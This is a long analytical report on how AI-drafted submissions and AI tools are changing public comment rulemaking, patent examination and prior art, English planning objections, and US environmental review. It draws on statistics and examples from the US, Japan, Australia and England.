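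### The Administrative Conference and H.R. 9643

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, addressed mass comments in 2021. According to GAO, it suggested using software to remove duplicates and said that agencies could post one copy of identical comments online or report how many they had received. It also advised flagging "computer-generated" comments, which it defined as those that software both writes and submits in place of a person. A comment that a chatbot writes but a person submits falls outside that definition.

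This advice predates ChatGPT, and ACUS is now revisiting the subject. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reported in April that ACUS was seeking consultants for a project on processing public comments. In October, ACUS asked the public how agencies should process them.

Congress is considering a bill on the same problem, H.R. 9643. As introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require agencies to:

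- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
- label mass comments, which it defines as large organised submissions of identical or substantively identical comments;
- adopt a policy within a year on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments.

The original text also let an agency post only one version of a mass comment, with a count of the rest. That would make a docket easier to read, but outsiders couldn't see a new fact that appeared only in an unposted version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee chairman offered at the July meeting, drops this option.

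The House oversight committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, the bill's latest step according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 lists only Republicans in favour and only Democrats against. The sponsor, Clay Higgins, had said that changes to the text addressed the minority's concerns (House Oversight Committee, *Markup Wrap Up*, 2026). A 2024 version had won committee votes from both parties (House Oversight Committee, 2024). It passed the House but got no further than the Senate's calendar (The Lobby, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*).

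Checking that submitters are human would stop a program that files comments by itself, but not a person who files comments under other people's names. Preventing that would require an identity check, which has its own drawbacks.

### Four different complaints about comments

People who object to "AI comments" may mean that a machine wrote them, that a campaign organised them, that the named senders never agreed to them, or that they tell the agency nothing relevant it didn't already know. A comment can have any of these faults without the others.

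| Comments | AI-written | Mass-organised | Falsely attributed | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Before ChatGPT | Largely | Millions | Mostly repetition |
| IRS, clean hydrogen | Not reported | Many | Not reported | Copies add no new points |
| IRS, digital assets | Some | Unclear | Not reported | Varies |
| South Coast emails | Disputed | Yes | Three of five who replied | Unclear |

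Mass campaigns, false attribution and worthless comments each need a different response, while AI writing by itself needs none. An agency can group the comments from a mass campaign and answer them once. If comments are falsely attributed, the agency should contact the people named as senders and perhaps a prosecutor. A worthless comment needs no answer, even if a person worked hard on it.

A roughly written comment can still be useful. One letter that South Coast AQMD (2025) posted is full of capitals and abrupt jumps, but the commenter makes two claims that engineers can check: ageing power lines may not be able to carry the extra load if millions of homes switch to electric heating, and gas is useful when the grid shuts down in high winds.

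Suppose Rosa lives in an old apartment building, and an electrician tells her that its wiring can't supply a heat pump and that an upgrade would cost $4,000 per home. She asks a chatbot to find the relevant table in a federal agency's cost estimate and sees that the estimate leaves out such upgrades. The chatbot drafts a three-page comment, which she checks and sends. A detector would probably flag the comment as AI-written, but if she is right, the agency must answer her point or risk losing in court. A policy of discarding AI-written comments would therefore exclude the kind of comment the procedure is meant to collect.

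H.R. 9643 would treat this version of Rosa's comment sensibly, because it defines a comment as computer-generated only if software primarily generated its *substance*, and the substance here came from her and the electrician. If she had instead pasted the estimate into a chatbot and the chatbot had noticed the omission, her comment would probably count as computer-generated, although the error in the estimate would be just as real. The bill has a clause stating that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but no such clause for computer-generated ones. An agency with a policy of ignoring them would still breach its duty under the 1946 Act to consider relevant material.

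If 5,000 neighbours also sent Rosa's comment, the agency would have a mass campaign but still only one point to answer. If a lobbyist sent it under a stranger's name, that would be deceptive, and the account of the electrician's visit would be worthless as testimony. The gap in the cost estimate would remain, though, and the agency could check it without knowing who sent the comment. Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments. If the chatbot had misread the table and the estimate did include the upgrades, the agency could dismiss the objection in a sentence, even though Rosa is a real person who wrote in good faith.

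## Patent applications, prior art and examiners' AI tools

Patent offices ought to handle a surge in AI-written submissions better than agencies that take public comments, because they charge fees, enforce strict rules of form and employ many trained examiners. So far they have mostly coped. Amateur inventors in Australia have begun filing far more applications, probably with AI, but few of these reach an examiner. The US office cut its backlog while it still barred patent examiners from using generative AI in official examination. Machine-written texts that nobody files as applications may pose a harder problem, because they too can count as prior art.

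### From draft to decision

A patent application describes an invention, usually with drawings, and sets out the claims. The office then takes it through four steps:

1. The office classifies the application by technical field, which determines who will examine it.
2. An examiner searches for prior art.
3. The examiner compares the claims with the search results. A claim is not new if a single earlier document discloses every part of it. It is obvious if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from existing knowledge, often by combining two documents. The description must also be enabling, meaning that it teaches such a person how to make and use the invention.
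4. The examiner sends a first office action, which usually raises objections. The applicant argues or narrows the claims, sometimes over several rounds, until the office grants or refuses the patent or the applicant gives up.

Suppose Mei claims a mug with a temperature sensor and a lamp that glows red when the drink is too hot. If an old catalogue shows exactly this mug, her claim is not new. If instead one document shows a mug with a sensor and another shows a kettle with a warning lamp, the examiner may call the claim obvious, but has to explain why a designer would have combined the two.

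AI can now help with most of these steps, though applicants have gone further with it than US patent examiners:

| Step | Applicants | US patent examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Chatbots write descriptions and claims | Not their task |
| Classification | Not their task | Machine learning, for years |
| Search | AI looks for earlier documents before filing | Similarity search since at least 2022 |
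| Examination | Chatbots can draft replies to objections | No generative AI as of April 2026, but trials planned |

Examiners have little reason to ask whether a chatbot wrote an application. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. But since November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has treated AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and questions inventorship during examination only if the application names an AI system as an inventor, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*.

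### Amateur inventors in Australia

The clearest sign of AI-assisted filing comes from Australia. An inventor there can start with a provisional application, which costs A$100 and reserves a date. Nobody examines it. To get a patent, the inventor must follow it with a standard application. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), a blog post by Mark Summerfield, compares filings from January to October of each year:

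| Type of application | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional, self-filed | 993 | 2,563 |
| Provisional, through an attorney | 2,456 | 2,416 |
| Standard, self-filed | 373 | 559 |
| Standard, through an attorney | 24,238 | 21,600 |

In 2025, self-filed provisional applications outnumbered those filed by attorneys for the first time in at least three decades. Self-filed applications had averaged 934 over the previous five years. About 84% of those filed in 2025 came from people and companies that had not appeared on any application since 2010, and one person filed 48.

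Summerfield sees no plausible explanation except generative AI. He has no direct evidence, because the texts are not public, but the pattern of filings supports him. If people were inventing more in general, attorneys should also have filed more provisional applications, and they didn't. The timing is a little hard to explain, since ChatGPT had been available for two years before the increase. Perhaps the chatbots of 2025 were the first that amateurs trusted with a patent application, or perhaps word took time to spread.

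Cheap drafting seems to raise the number of provisional applications, but its effect on examiners is much smaller. In 2017 Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to no further action. At that rate, the 1,629 provisional applications above the old average would lead to about 160 standard applications, less than 1% of all standard filings. More people may now file a standard application, since a chatbot can draft that too. If half of the 1,629 led to standard applications, these would make up nearly 4% of standard filings.

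Meanwhile attorneys filed 2,638 fewer standard applications than a year earlier, and self-filers only 186 more. Each of those extra applications would have to take about 14 times as long to examine as an attorney's for the total examination work to stay the same. They may well take longer, but a factor of 14 is hard to believe. Summerfield expects AI drafts that look professional but leave out how to put the invention into practice, which an applicant can't add later without losing the original date. He also expects some applicants to understand neither the examiners' reports nor the AI-written replies they send.

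### SoftBank and a record December in Japan

Large companies can afford to file far more patent applications than any amateur could. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, now owns more generative-AI patent families (sets of applications that cover one invention) than anyone else. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counts 2,985 of them. SoftBank filed virtually all of these in 2023, and they became public in 2025.

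By a broader count, more than 3,500 of SoftBank's AI-related applications became public in April 2025 alone, according to *AI-Related Inventions in Japan* (2025), a summary by the Japanese patent attorneys' association (JPAA). They range from telecoms to healthcare, and many of the inventions share one structure, in which software automatically extracts a problem and then generates a solution. This uniformity would make them easy to draft with AI. Summerfield mentions reports that AI was probably a factor, but neither WIPO nor JPAA establishes that it wrote the applications. The 3,500 applications equal about 1% of the roughly 300,000 that Japan receives in a year.

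A much larger surge came later. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) shows 358,313 patent applications in 2025, up from 306,855 in 2024, with 82,188 filed in December 2025. The same tables imply that nearly all of the increase came that month, because filings in the other eleven months, including those for utility models (a simpler kind of right), were about 280,500 in both years.

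Nearly all of the surge was domestic, because applications from abroad rose by only about 1,000 over the year, according to the EU-Japan Centre. The 2023 filings make SoftBank an obvious suspect again, but offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so the names and texts may not come out until about June 2027. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the surge unusual and gives no cause. A single filer with thousands of drafts would explain the spike better than thousands of newcomers using chatbots, who would be unlikely to all file in December.

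The surge has not yet added to examiners' work. In Japan, an application joins the examination queue only when someone requests examination, which must happen within three years of filing. These requests fell by 2.3% in 2025, to 223,235, according to the JPO. If the filers eventually request examination of all the extra 51,000 or so applications, that would add 23% to one year's requests, or about 8% a year if spread over three years. If they request none, the applications lapse, and examiners never read them except as prior art.

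The JPO seems to have handled the mass filings with its ordinary procedures, while its recent work on AI concerns machine-generated prior art. It can already add capacity without AI by outsourcing prior art searches. Outside search organisations carried out 131,000 of these for its examiners in fiscal 2024, according to the JPO. In 2014 the office set a ten-year goal of sending a first office action within ten months, and *特許庁の最近の取組について* (Yasuda, 2025) reports that it met this goal in fiscal 2023. The average wait for a first action is now 9.1 months.

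### The reported 9% fall in US applications

Press reports in January 2026 seemed to show the opposite trend in the United States. *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026) reported that the number of applications *filed* had fallen by 9% in 2025, to the lowest level since 2019. The figure comes from IFI CLAIMS, a patent data company owned by Digital Science. Digital Science's release, *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), doesn't specify whether the "applications" are filings or publications.

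The IFI CLAIMS figures almost certainly count published applications, because the firm sorts applications by company and technology, which an outsider can do only once the texts are public. The 18-month secrecy period starts with the earliest filing for the invention, so applications published during 2025 mostly go back to first filings between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The 9% fall is therefore weak evidence of what people filed in 2025. The figures also leave out applicants who want protection only in the United States and have asked the office not to publish, a group that probably includes many amateurs.

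USPTO director John Squires, however, said in April 2026 that the office had received more new applications. He didn't say how many more or how many of them involved AI. Summerfield's estimate that the office is probably getting tens of thousands of AI-drafted applications is only a guess.

### The US office's tools

The USPTO's established AI tools for patents help with classification and search. Similarity search takes the text of an application and returns related patent documents. It may find a patent on a "drinking vessel" that a keyword search for "mug" misses.

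Patent examiners may not yet use generative AI for official examination, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of a USPTO webinar in April. Supervisors have been able to try an approved tool since the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Over the following year the office planned small pilots in which AI would outline what a claim covers, summarise the invention and match each part of a claim to a passage in an earlier document. It says that it will expand the pilots only if there is clear evidence that they improve quality, that every suggestion must be traceable to a source, and that the examiner remains the author. If the pilots succeed, examiners will delegate summarising and drafting to AI as well as searching.

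Trademark staff, who register names and logos, have adopted AI tools faster. USPTO's *Head of the class* describes Scout, a language model that summarises information, researches topics and drafts text. Every trademark unit, including the attorneys who examine applications, has had access to it since 1 July 2026. A second tool, Class ACT, assigns each trademark application to a class of goods or services and adds codes that make its images searchable. Released in March 2026, it had analysed 250,000 applications by the summer. An official said it had turned "5 months into 5 seconds" for classification, though applicants still wait for an attorney to examine the mark.

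IPWatchdog suggests that classification suits AI better than prior art search because it is a bounded task with answers that people can verify. An attorney can see at once that an AI tool has classified a shoe brand as furniture. But an examiner who receives ten irrelevant documents can't tell from the list whether a relevant one exists.

The USPTO tested automated search in a pilot called ASAP!, which began in October 2025. An applicant petitioned to join on the day of filing. If the office agreed, an AI tool used the application's text and classification to search US and foreign patent documents. Before an examiner started on the case, the office sent the applicant a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The applicant could ignore the list, amend the claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and get some fees back. Abandonments could have reduced examiners' work without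 the office turning anyone away. If the application went ahead, USPTO rules required the examiner to consider the listed documents like any others in the office's files, so the tool supplemented the human search.

The USPTO's ASAP! Search Pilot attracted few applicants. The office raised the number of places to 3,200, waived the $450 fee in March and extended the deadline from 20 April to 1 June, but by 16 April 2026 it had received only 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). One participating attorney commented on the article that three of the ten documents listed by the search were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were irrelevant. This is an anonymous complaint about one application, and satisfied participants have less reason to comment. Applicants may also have stayed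 away because the list goes into a file that later becomes public, and a competitor could use it against the patent.

The pilot is now closed. The USPTO had planned to study how applicants responded to the lists and whether it could produce them on a larger scale, but its page on the pilot gives no results. The law firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton thinks the pilot probably ended for lack of interest. With so few participants, an evaluation could hardly have shown whether early search results save examiners time.

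### How the US backlog shrank

According to USPTO (2026), the office's stock of unexamined applications fell 7%, from a peak of 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 on 6 April 2026. For the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had also sent more first office actions since the start of the fiscal year than the office had received new applications. This recent record counts against premise 4, that human reading capacity can't keep up with volume.

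The office gives no breakdown of the causes, but simple accounting rules some of them out:

change in backlog = new applications − first office actions − applications withdrawn before examination

If Squires is right that filings rose, a drop in filings can't be the main reason the backlog fell. Generative AI can't have contributed much either, because patent examiners weren't allowed to use it in their official work, and Scout and Class ACT are for trademark work. ASAP! involved too few applications to matter. Similarity search may have helped, but examiners had it for years while the backlog climbed to its peak.

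The remaining explanations are more examiners, more output from each examiner, or both. The office was about halfway to its hiring goal in April. It had also set a target of virtually eliminating applications that would otherwise wait more than 36 months. Squires credited the examiners' hard work. New examiners need training before they produce much, so experienced staff probably did most of the extra work. To settle this, the USPTO would have to publish the number of first actions per examiner, separately for new and experienced staff.

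An application leaves the backlog when it gets its first office action, even if years of argument follow. An office can therefore shrink the backlog by moving examiners from old cases to new ones, which lengthens the wait at later stages. The USPTO says it exceeded its targets for legal quality over the same period, but those targets wouldn't reveal such a shift.

South Korea has a similar record. Park Byung-wook (2026) reports in *소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다* that the average wait for examination fell from 16.1 months in 2024 to 14.7 in 2025, and that the government is hiring more examiners in AI and computing. He also mentions reports that many more individuals are using AI to file without an attorney. So premise 4 has failed in three patent offices, at least for now, probably partly because applicants pay fees that let an office hire as filings grow.

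However, if the USPTO receives half a million new applications a year, a lasting 10% increase would cancel most of its 15-month gain within a year unless output rose again. A surge like Japan's in December would also be harder to absorb in the United States, because an ordinary application there enters the examination queue without a separate request.

### Prior art that nobody submits

An author can obstruct a patent by making the idea public first, without dealing with a patent office. Companies have long done this deliberately through defensive publication, in which they publish ideas they don't want to patent so that nobody else can patent them. Park recommends the practice to Korean firms and points out that AI can automate it.

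In 2016, the artist Alexander Reben used software to recombine text from US patents and published the results online in an attempt to make the ideas unpatentable. He called the project All Prior Art. In his 2021 article *The Library of Babel for Prior Art*, Lucas Yordy warned that mass-produced disclosures could weaken the incentive to invent. The title refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library containing every possible book. Such a library is nearly useless because finding the true book in it is as hard as writing it.

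A small version is easy to build. A program can write a sentence for each of the 10 million combinations of 1,000 household objects, 100 sensors and 100 kinds of alarm, and one of those sentences will describe Mei's mug. Whether that sentence can defeat her claim depends mainly on two tests.

Generated text must be publicly accessible to count as prior art. US courts ask whether an interested person with ordinary skill in the field could have found the document with reasonable diligence. Ten million sentences in an unindexed file might fail this test. But if a search engine covers the site, a designer who types "mug, temperature sensor, red lamp" may find the right sentence in seconds. Better search tools therefore make more generated text usable as prior art.

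The other test is enablement, which applies to earlier documents as well as to applications. The JPO's *AI発明の保護に関して*, a March 2026 study of AI and patent law, compares the rules. In Japan, an examiner can't cite a product described in a document unless it is clear that a skilled person could have made it. The European Patent Office also requires enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the subject matter. US examiners may presume that a document is enabling if it discloses every part of the claim, and the applicant then has to prove otherwise. The US rule suits documents by people who built what they described, but it can also make applicants pay to rebut generated disclosures that cost almost nothing to produce.

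The enablement requirement filters disclosures much better in some fields than in others. Any competent designer could build a mug from a one-sentence description, so the description is probably enabling. But suppose a program pairs 1,000 compounds with 500 diseases and publishes 500,000 claims that one treats the other. A few will turn out to be true by luck. If those counted as prior art, a company that spent years proving one of them could lose its patent because of a sentence from which doctors learned nothing. According to *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点* (Nakayama, 2026), Japan's Intellectual Property High Court said in a February 2025 case about a treatment for movement disorders that a disclosure of doubtful workability should not easily defeat a medical use that does work.

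Neither test depends on who wrote the document. Japanese scholars disagree about whether the word "invention" in their patent law implies a human creator, but Nakayama finds broad agreement that AI output can count as prior art, since nobody should get exclusive rights over something the public can already use, whatever its origin. The JPO's researchers interviewed 11 companies and research institutions and five legal experts, and none wanted to exclude a document just because AI had generated it. Many of the companies feared mass publication and the work of searching through it, but most thought the existing enablement rule would be enough if offices applied it properly.

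The test would probably protect most good patents, but it wouldn't save much reading, because an examiner can apply it only after finding and reading the document. In the household example, 10,000 of the generated sentences describe a mug with some sensor and some alarm. Suppose nine out of ten of Mei's search results come from this group and each result takes five minutes to assess. To read ten documents written by people, the examiner has to read 100 in total, which takes more than eight hours instead of 50 minutes. An examiner who stops after 50 minutes will typically have read only one of the ten. The office can't charge the author a fee or return the text for correction, because the author never submitted anything.

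An office can leave such websites out of its search. The ASAP! tool, for instance, searched only patents and published applications. This saves examiners time, but the excluded texts are still legally prior art. A competitor with a million dollars at stake may search harder, find one after the office has granted the patent, and ask a court to cancel it. The work then moves from the patent office to the court, and by then Mei may have built a business on the patent.

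Mass patent applications bypass even this defence. Once the JPO publishes an application, its text enters the databases that examiners search, even if no one requests examination. Park suspects many of SoftBank's applications are in effect defensive publications, though he also expects the company to use its portfolio for licences and lawsuits. If the 51,000 extra applications from December 2025 become public in 2027, examiners who read Japanese patents will have more to search, whatever their country.

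### Obviousness when inventors have AI

Generated text matters even more for obviousness, because an objection can combine documents. With 100 relevant documents there are 4,950 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Software can search for promising pairs. Legal systems also seem more willing to use weak documents for obviousness than for novelty. Nakayama notes that in the United States, a publication with too little detail to defeat novelty can still count towards obviousness. In Japan the point is unsettled. Some scholars argue that an unworkable text may still give a skilled reader a useful hint, while others reply that only someone who already knows the invention would see the hint.

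AI may also change what counts as obvious in patent law. Obviousness depends on what a hypothetical person with ordinary skill would have thought of, and if ordinary engineers use chatbots, that person presumably does too. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public how AI affects this standard and whether prior art needs a human author. Snell & Wilmer report that two years later the office was still monitoring what a skilled person with AI tools can do and had not ruled out further guidance.

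An examiner could test whether Mei's mug is obvious by asking a chatbot how to stop people burning their mouths on hot drinks. If it proposes a sensor and a red lamp, the idea seems obvious. But the result depends on how many times the examiner asks. If the chatbot gives this answer 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts. The wording of the question also matters, because an examiner who has read the application may unintentionally steer the chatbot towards the answer. The test would also need a model that was available when Mei filed, because a newer one might have been trained on her published application.

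A higher standard would reduce the number of applications if it discouraged people from filing ideas that any chatbot can produce, but it would also make each examination harder. An expert interviewed by the JPO's researchers worried that if an application doesn't reveal which AI tools the inventor used, the examiner may be unable to judge it at the level of a skilled person. An examiner without those tools would have to guess what is easy for someone who has them. Patent offices would therefore have a reason to adopt AI even if the number of applications stopped growing, because the legal test would depend on what AI can do.

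## Planning objections, environmental review and permits

A patent examiner deals mostly with one applicant. A planning officer has a developer on one side and neighbours on the other, and often hands the case to elected councillors for the final decision. All of them can use AI, so a longer text from one side can lead to longer texts from the rest. Developers in England already use it for planning statements and heritage assessments, residents for objections, and councils for processing both, according to Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*

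### How English councils weigh objections

Councils decide applications on planning grounds, such as traffic, design and conflict with the local plan (the council's policy on what can be built where). A fall in the value of a neighbouring house doesn't count, and officially neither does the number of objections. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* explains that officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. Officers still have to read and record every letter, even if what it says is wrong.

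Duck reports that objection totals carry political weight with councillors even when the points are weak. *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)*, a blog post, quotes one seller of AI-written letters telling customers on its website that more objections make a stronger case for rejection, and asking them to share the site with their neighbours. This claim is wrong in planning law but may be partly right about committee politics. Developers who are refused permission can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body that looks at the case afresh and can make a council pay costs if it refused unreasonably.

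### Objections for £45

The website Objector analyses a planning application and ranks the possible objections by likely impact. If it finds valid grounds, users can pay £45 for letters, reports, a video and speeches, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use*. A rival charges £99 for a letter. In The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, Objector's co-founder Hannah George says the service "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. Her point is fair because developers have always had consultants.

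Objector's makers say that two AI systems check each other's work to limit errors. If each missed one invented citation in ten, both would miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but probably more in practice because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) notes that invented court cases and appeal decisions have reportedly appeared in some AI-written objections.

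An objector to a 160-home scheme accidentally sent the council their entire ChatGPT conversation. After getting a first draft, they had asked whether there was anything else to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of other developments, none of which the objector had seemed worried about before. Any of these could be a valid ground for objection, and an officer would have to consider it. But councils consult neighbours partly to learn what local people know, and an officer who saw only the finished letter could not have told which concerns were the objector's own.

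Longwall also describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-generated emails about one application. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement. If the developer's consultants answer the critique point by point, the planning officer has a third document to read.

### A campaign in Manchester

The largest campaign in England with a published figure produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. In *Drowning in AI tide*, Peters calls it a confirmed AI-driven campaign. Residents were signing form letters long before chatbots existed, and the figure doesn't show how many of the objectors would have objected without AI.

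Manchester City Council's *How to comment on a planning application* requires comments in writing, with a name and contact details, on matters the council can consider. Those rules exclude anonymous letters but allow objections from 1,588 residents who use the same tool. If each objection ran to 1,000 words, an officer who reads 250 words a minute would need about 106 hours, or nearly three working weeks. That is a serious burden for one application, but a council could manage it if such campaigns were rare. Software that groups similar letters could save much of that time.

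### Neighbours who did not exist

The best-documented English case of invented objectors concerned a licence rather than planning permission. When the police asked Westminster City Council to review the licence of Heaven, an LGBT nightclub, the council received many emails supporting the review, apparently from local residents. The club's barrister, Philip Kolvin, wrote in Local Government Lawyer that the emails were variants of each other and had plainly been written by AI. Anyone could have noticed without an AI detector that four first names made up about a quarter of the more than 2,000 signatures on a petition, which included 144 Ryans, 128 Zoes, 124 Theos and 116 Olivias.

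The council declined to investigate and admitted everything into evidence, so the club's owner had to investigate while fighting for his licence. The council's licensing sub-committee discounted the false emails after hearing evidence on whether the senders existed, as 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub* reports. In April 2026 a local businessman admitted producing two of them and pleaded guilty to making a false statement. He received a 12-month conditional discharge and had to pay £111, according to Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. That sum would hardly deter anyone with a large commercial interest in a decision, although a criminal record might.

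Kolvin doesn't want councils to reject AI-written letters, since someone who struggles with English may need the help. He suggests that officers treat AI as a risk factor and make basic checks that the sender is real. Murray would go further and have councils rely more on meeting people face to face. This would make it harder to submit objections from invented neighbours, but it would also change who gets heard. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 California cities in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, and more likely to be male and to own their homes than the average resident.

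### Instructions for chatbots

The Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which advises English councils, has tried to improve AI-written objections at the source. PAS's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* addresses the chatbots directly, and councils can adapt the text for their own websites. It tells an AI system to:

- ask for the site address and application reference;
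- cite only sources it can verify, and admit when it can't confirm a policy or court case;
- leave out irrelevant matters such as property values;
- keep an objection to an application to 800–1,000 words, unless the matter is complex;
- add a footer stating that AI assisted with the text.

At 400 words a page, the 160-page critique in the Midlands would have been about 64,000 words, so keeping to the recommended length would have cut it by 98%. But a chatbot can follow the guidelines only if it finds them while searching, or if the user or the council's website supplies them. Companies that sell objections can ignore them. Under the guidelines, AI platforms also shouldn't encourage automated mass submissions, but 1,588 people could still each ask for one letter of a reasonable length.

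The Planning Inspectorate relies on disclosure instead. Since September 2024 it has asked anyone who uses AI in an appeal to name the tool, say what they used it for, and take responsibility for the accuracy of the result. In a Wiltshire appeal, an inspector suspected that one objector had used AI without declaring it, which he said would amount to unreasonable behaviour. Longwall wants the same rule for ordinary planning applications, along with word limits and firm deadlines. A reader commented that labelling each passage is impractical because people draft with AI over many sessions. A simple declaration of responsibility avoids that problem and might persuade some people to check their citations, though an officer would still have to read each letter.

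### PlanAI in Cambridge and five other places

In 21 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI tools explicitly in response. One use is to analyse consultations on local plans, in which people comment on the council's policies rather than on a particular building. The planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire developed PlanAI for this with the University of Liverpool. It matches each part of a submission to a policy or chapter, then summarises all the comments on each policy, chapter or site.

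In a 2025 trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, about 70 times as fast as the 18.5 hours it took by hand. These figures come from *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post by the housing ministry (MHCLG), which funded the work. The ministry says that the trial also compared the quality of the summaries, and that the AI versions gave clear breakdowns of themes. It doesn't give a score or the number of points the tool missed, and a clear summary can still omit a fact that only one resident mentioned, such as that a field floods.

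A council could check for omissions by picking 100 comments at random and looking for the substance of each in the summary. Even if it found all 100, the true omission rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 90 comments out of 3,000. The council would need a larger sample to be confident of a lower rate.

Five more authorities tested PlanAI in 2026, with efficiency gains of about 90%, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). That figure covers only one part of the job. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. In Greenwich, which received 3,000 comments from 600 people, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policy. Some reports didn't at first distinguish issues raised in many responses from those raised in only a few.

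If an officer took five minutes to read and summarise each of Greenwich's 3,000 comments, the work would take 250 hours. A 90% saving would cut this to 25 hours, but preparation would add about 93 hours if it took one person two and a half weeks. The total would be 118 hours, so the tool would still save about half of the work. With only 18.5 hours of reading to replace, as in the Cambridge trial, the same preparation would make the tool slower than doing the work by hand. Preparation should get quicker with practice, and councils may have to remove personal details anyway before they publish comments.

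Cambridge let people refuse AI summarising in its latest consultation. About 5% did, and officers analysed those responses by hand. The council also offered a tool that summarises a comment as the person submits it and lets them correct the summary. This safeguard takes little effort, because the person who wrote the comment knows best what the summary left out. The software can still lose a point later, when it combines thousands of comments.

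### From eight weeks to four

The government is also testing AI on planning applications themselves. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a prototype, built by Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty, that officers in Dorset, Camden and Barnet began testing in May. It sorts applications, finds the relevant policies and past decisions, and flags constraints on the site. An officer still makes the decision. A separate tool, Extract, turns old planning documents into usable data and is available to every council in England.

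The aim is to cut the time for householder applications, such as those for extensions and conservatories, from eight weeks to four. But councils must generally give neighbours 21 days to comment before deciding. If officers start the other work only after that, they would have one week for it instead of five. They can do some of it while they wait for comments, but even instant processing would leave a three-week wait.

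Duck notes that the Financial Times presented the prototype as a counter to AI-generated objections. It could help indirectly by giving officers more time, but applications for small projects such as conservatories rarely attract large numbers of letters. Deborah Evans, who heads the association Lawyers in Local Government, told Peters that using AI to respond doesn't necessarily work, and that many councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their concerns aloud.

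### Environmental review in the United States

Large projects often need a separate study of their environmental effects. Germany has seen a surge in comments on such studies that Schmitz and colleagues count among their cases, and authorities there dismissed responses in batches. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major action before they take it, and approving a private mine or pipeline can count as an action. The Act doesn't forbid harmful projects. It requires the agency to examine the harm and disclose it. AI can help with each step:

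1. *Choosing the level of review.* Routine actions fall under a categorical exclusion and need little analysis. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, and if they are likely to be significant, a full environmental impact statement. An applicant can have AI look for an exclusion that fits, while the agency searches for similar past projects.
2. *Scoping.* For a full statement, the agency asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study. Opponents can use AI to suggest hundreds, and the agency can use it to group them.
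3. *Surveys and drafting.* Specialists count birds, test water and model traffic. AI can turn their results into chapters, but it can't do the fieldwork.
4. *Comments.* If the agency publishes a draft, people comment on it, and the final statement responds. AI can help both sides write and can sort the comments for the agency.
5. *Decision and lawsuit.* Opponents can search the agency's files for gaps, and the agency can use similar software to find the passage that answers them.

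Since 2023, agencies have had to let applicants prepare environmental review documents under supervision, so a developer's AI-written draft can become the government's analysis. The agency must take responsibility for the draft's contents and evaluate it independently, which is hard to do well if the reviewer reads only an AI summary.

The 2023 law also limits a statement to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. Citations and appendices don't count, so a long AI-written analysis can move to an appendix. In 2025 several agencies made it optional to publish a draft for comment. This reduced the number of comments they would have to read, with no need for AI or a fee, but people lost a chance to correct mistakes before the decision.

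### PermitAI

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, is developing tools for environmental reviews called PermitAI. It first had to collect the review documents, which were scattered across agencies' websites in inconsistent formats. Its second public collection contains more than 100,000 documents. An official planning a review of a solar farm can use them to look up how earlier reviews dealt with desert tortoises. But the official, or a model drafting the text, may copy an old conclusion that doesn't fit the new site.

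The White House's Permitting Technology Action Plan of May 2025 calls for agencies to adopt common data standards, connect their systems, and use software to screen projects, track cases and analyse comments. Much of this is ordinary computing rather than AI. When an applicant has to send the same map to four agencies, a shared database saves more time than using a chatbot to summarise the map for each agency.

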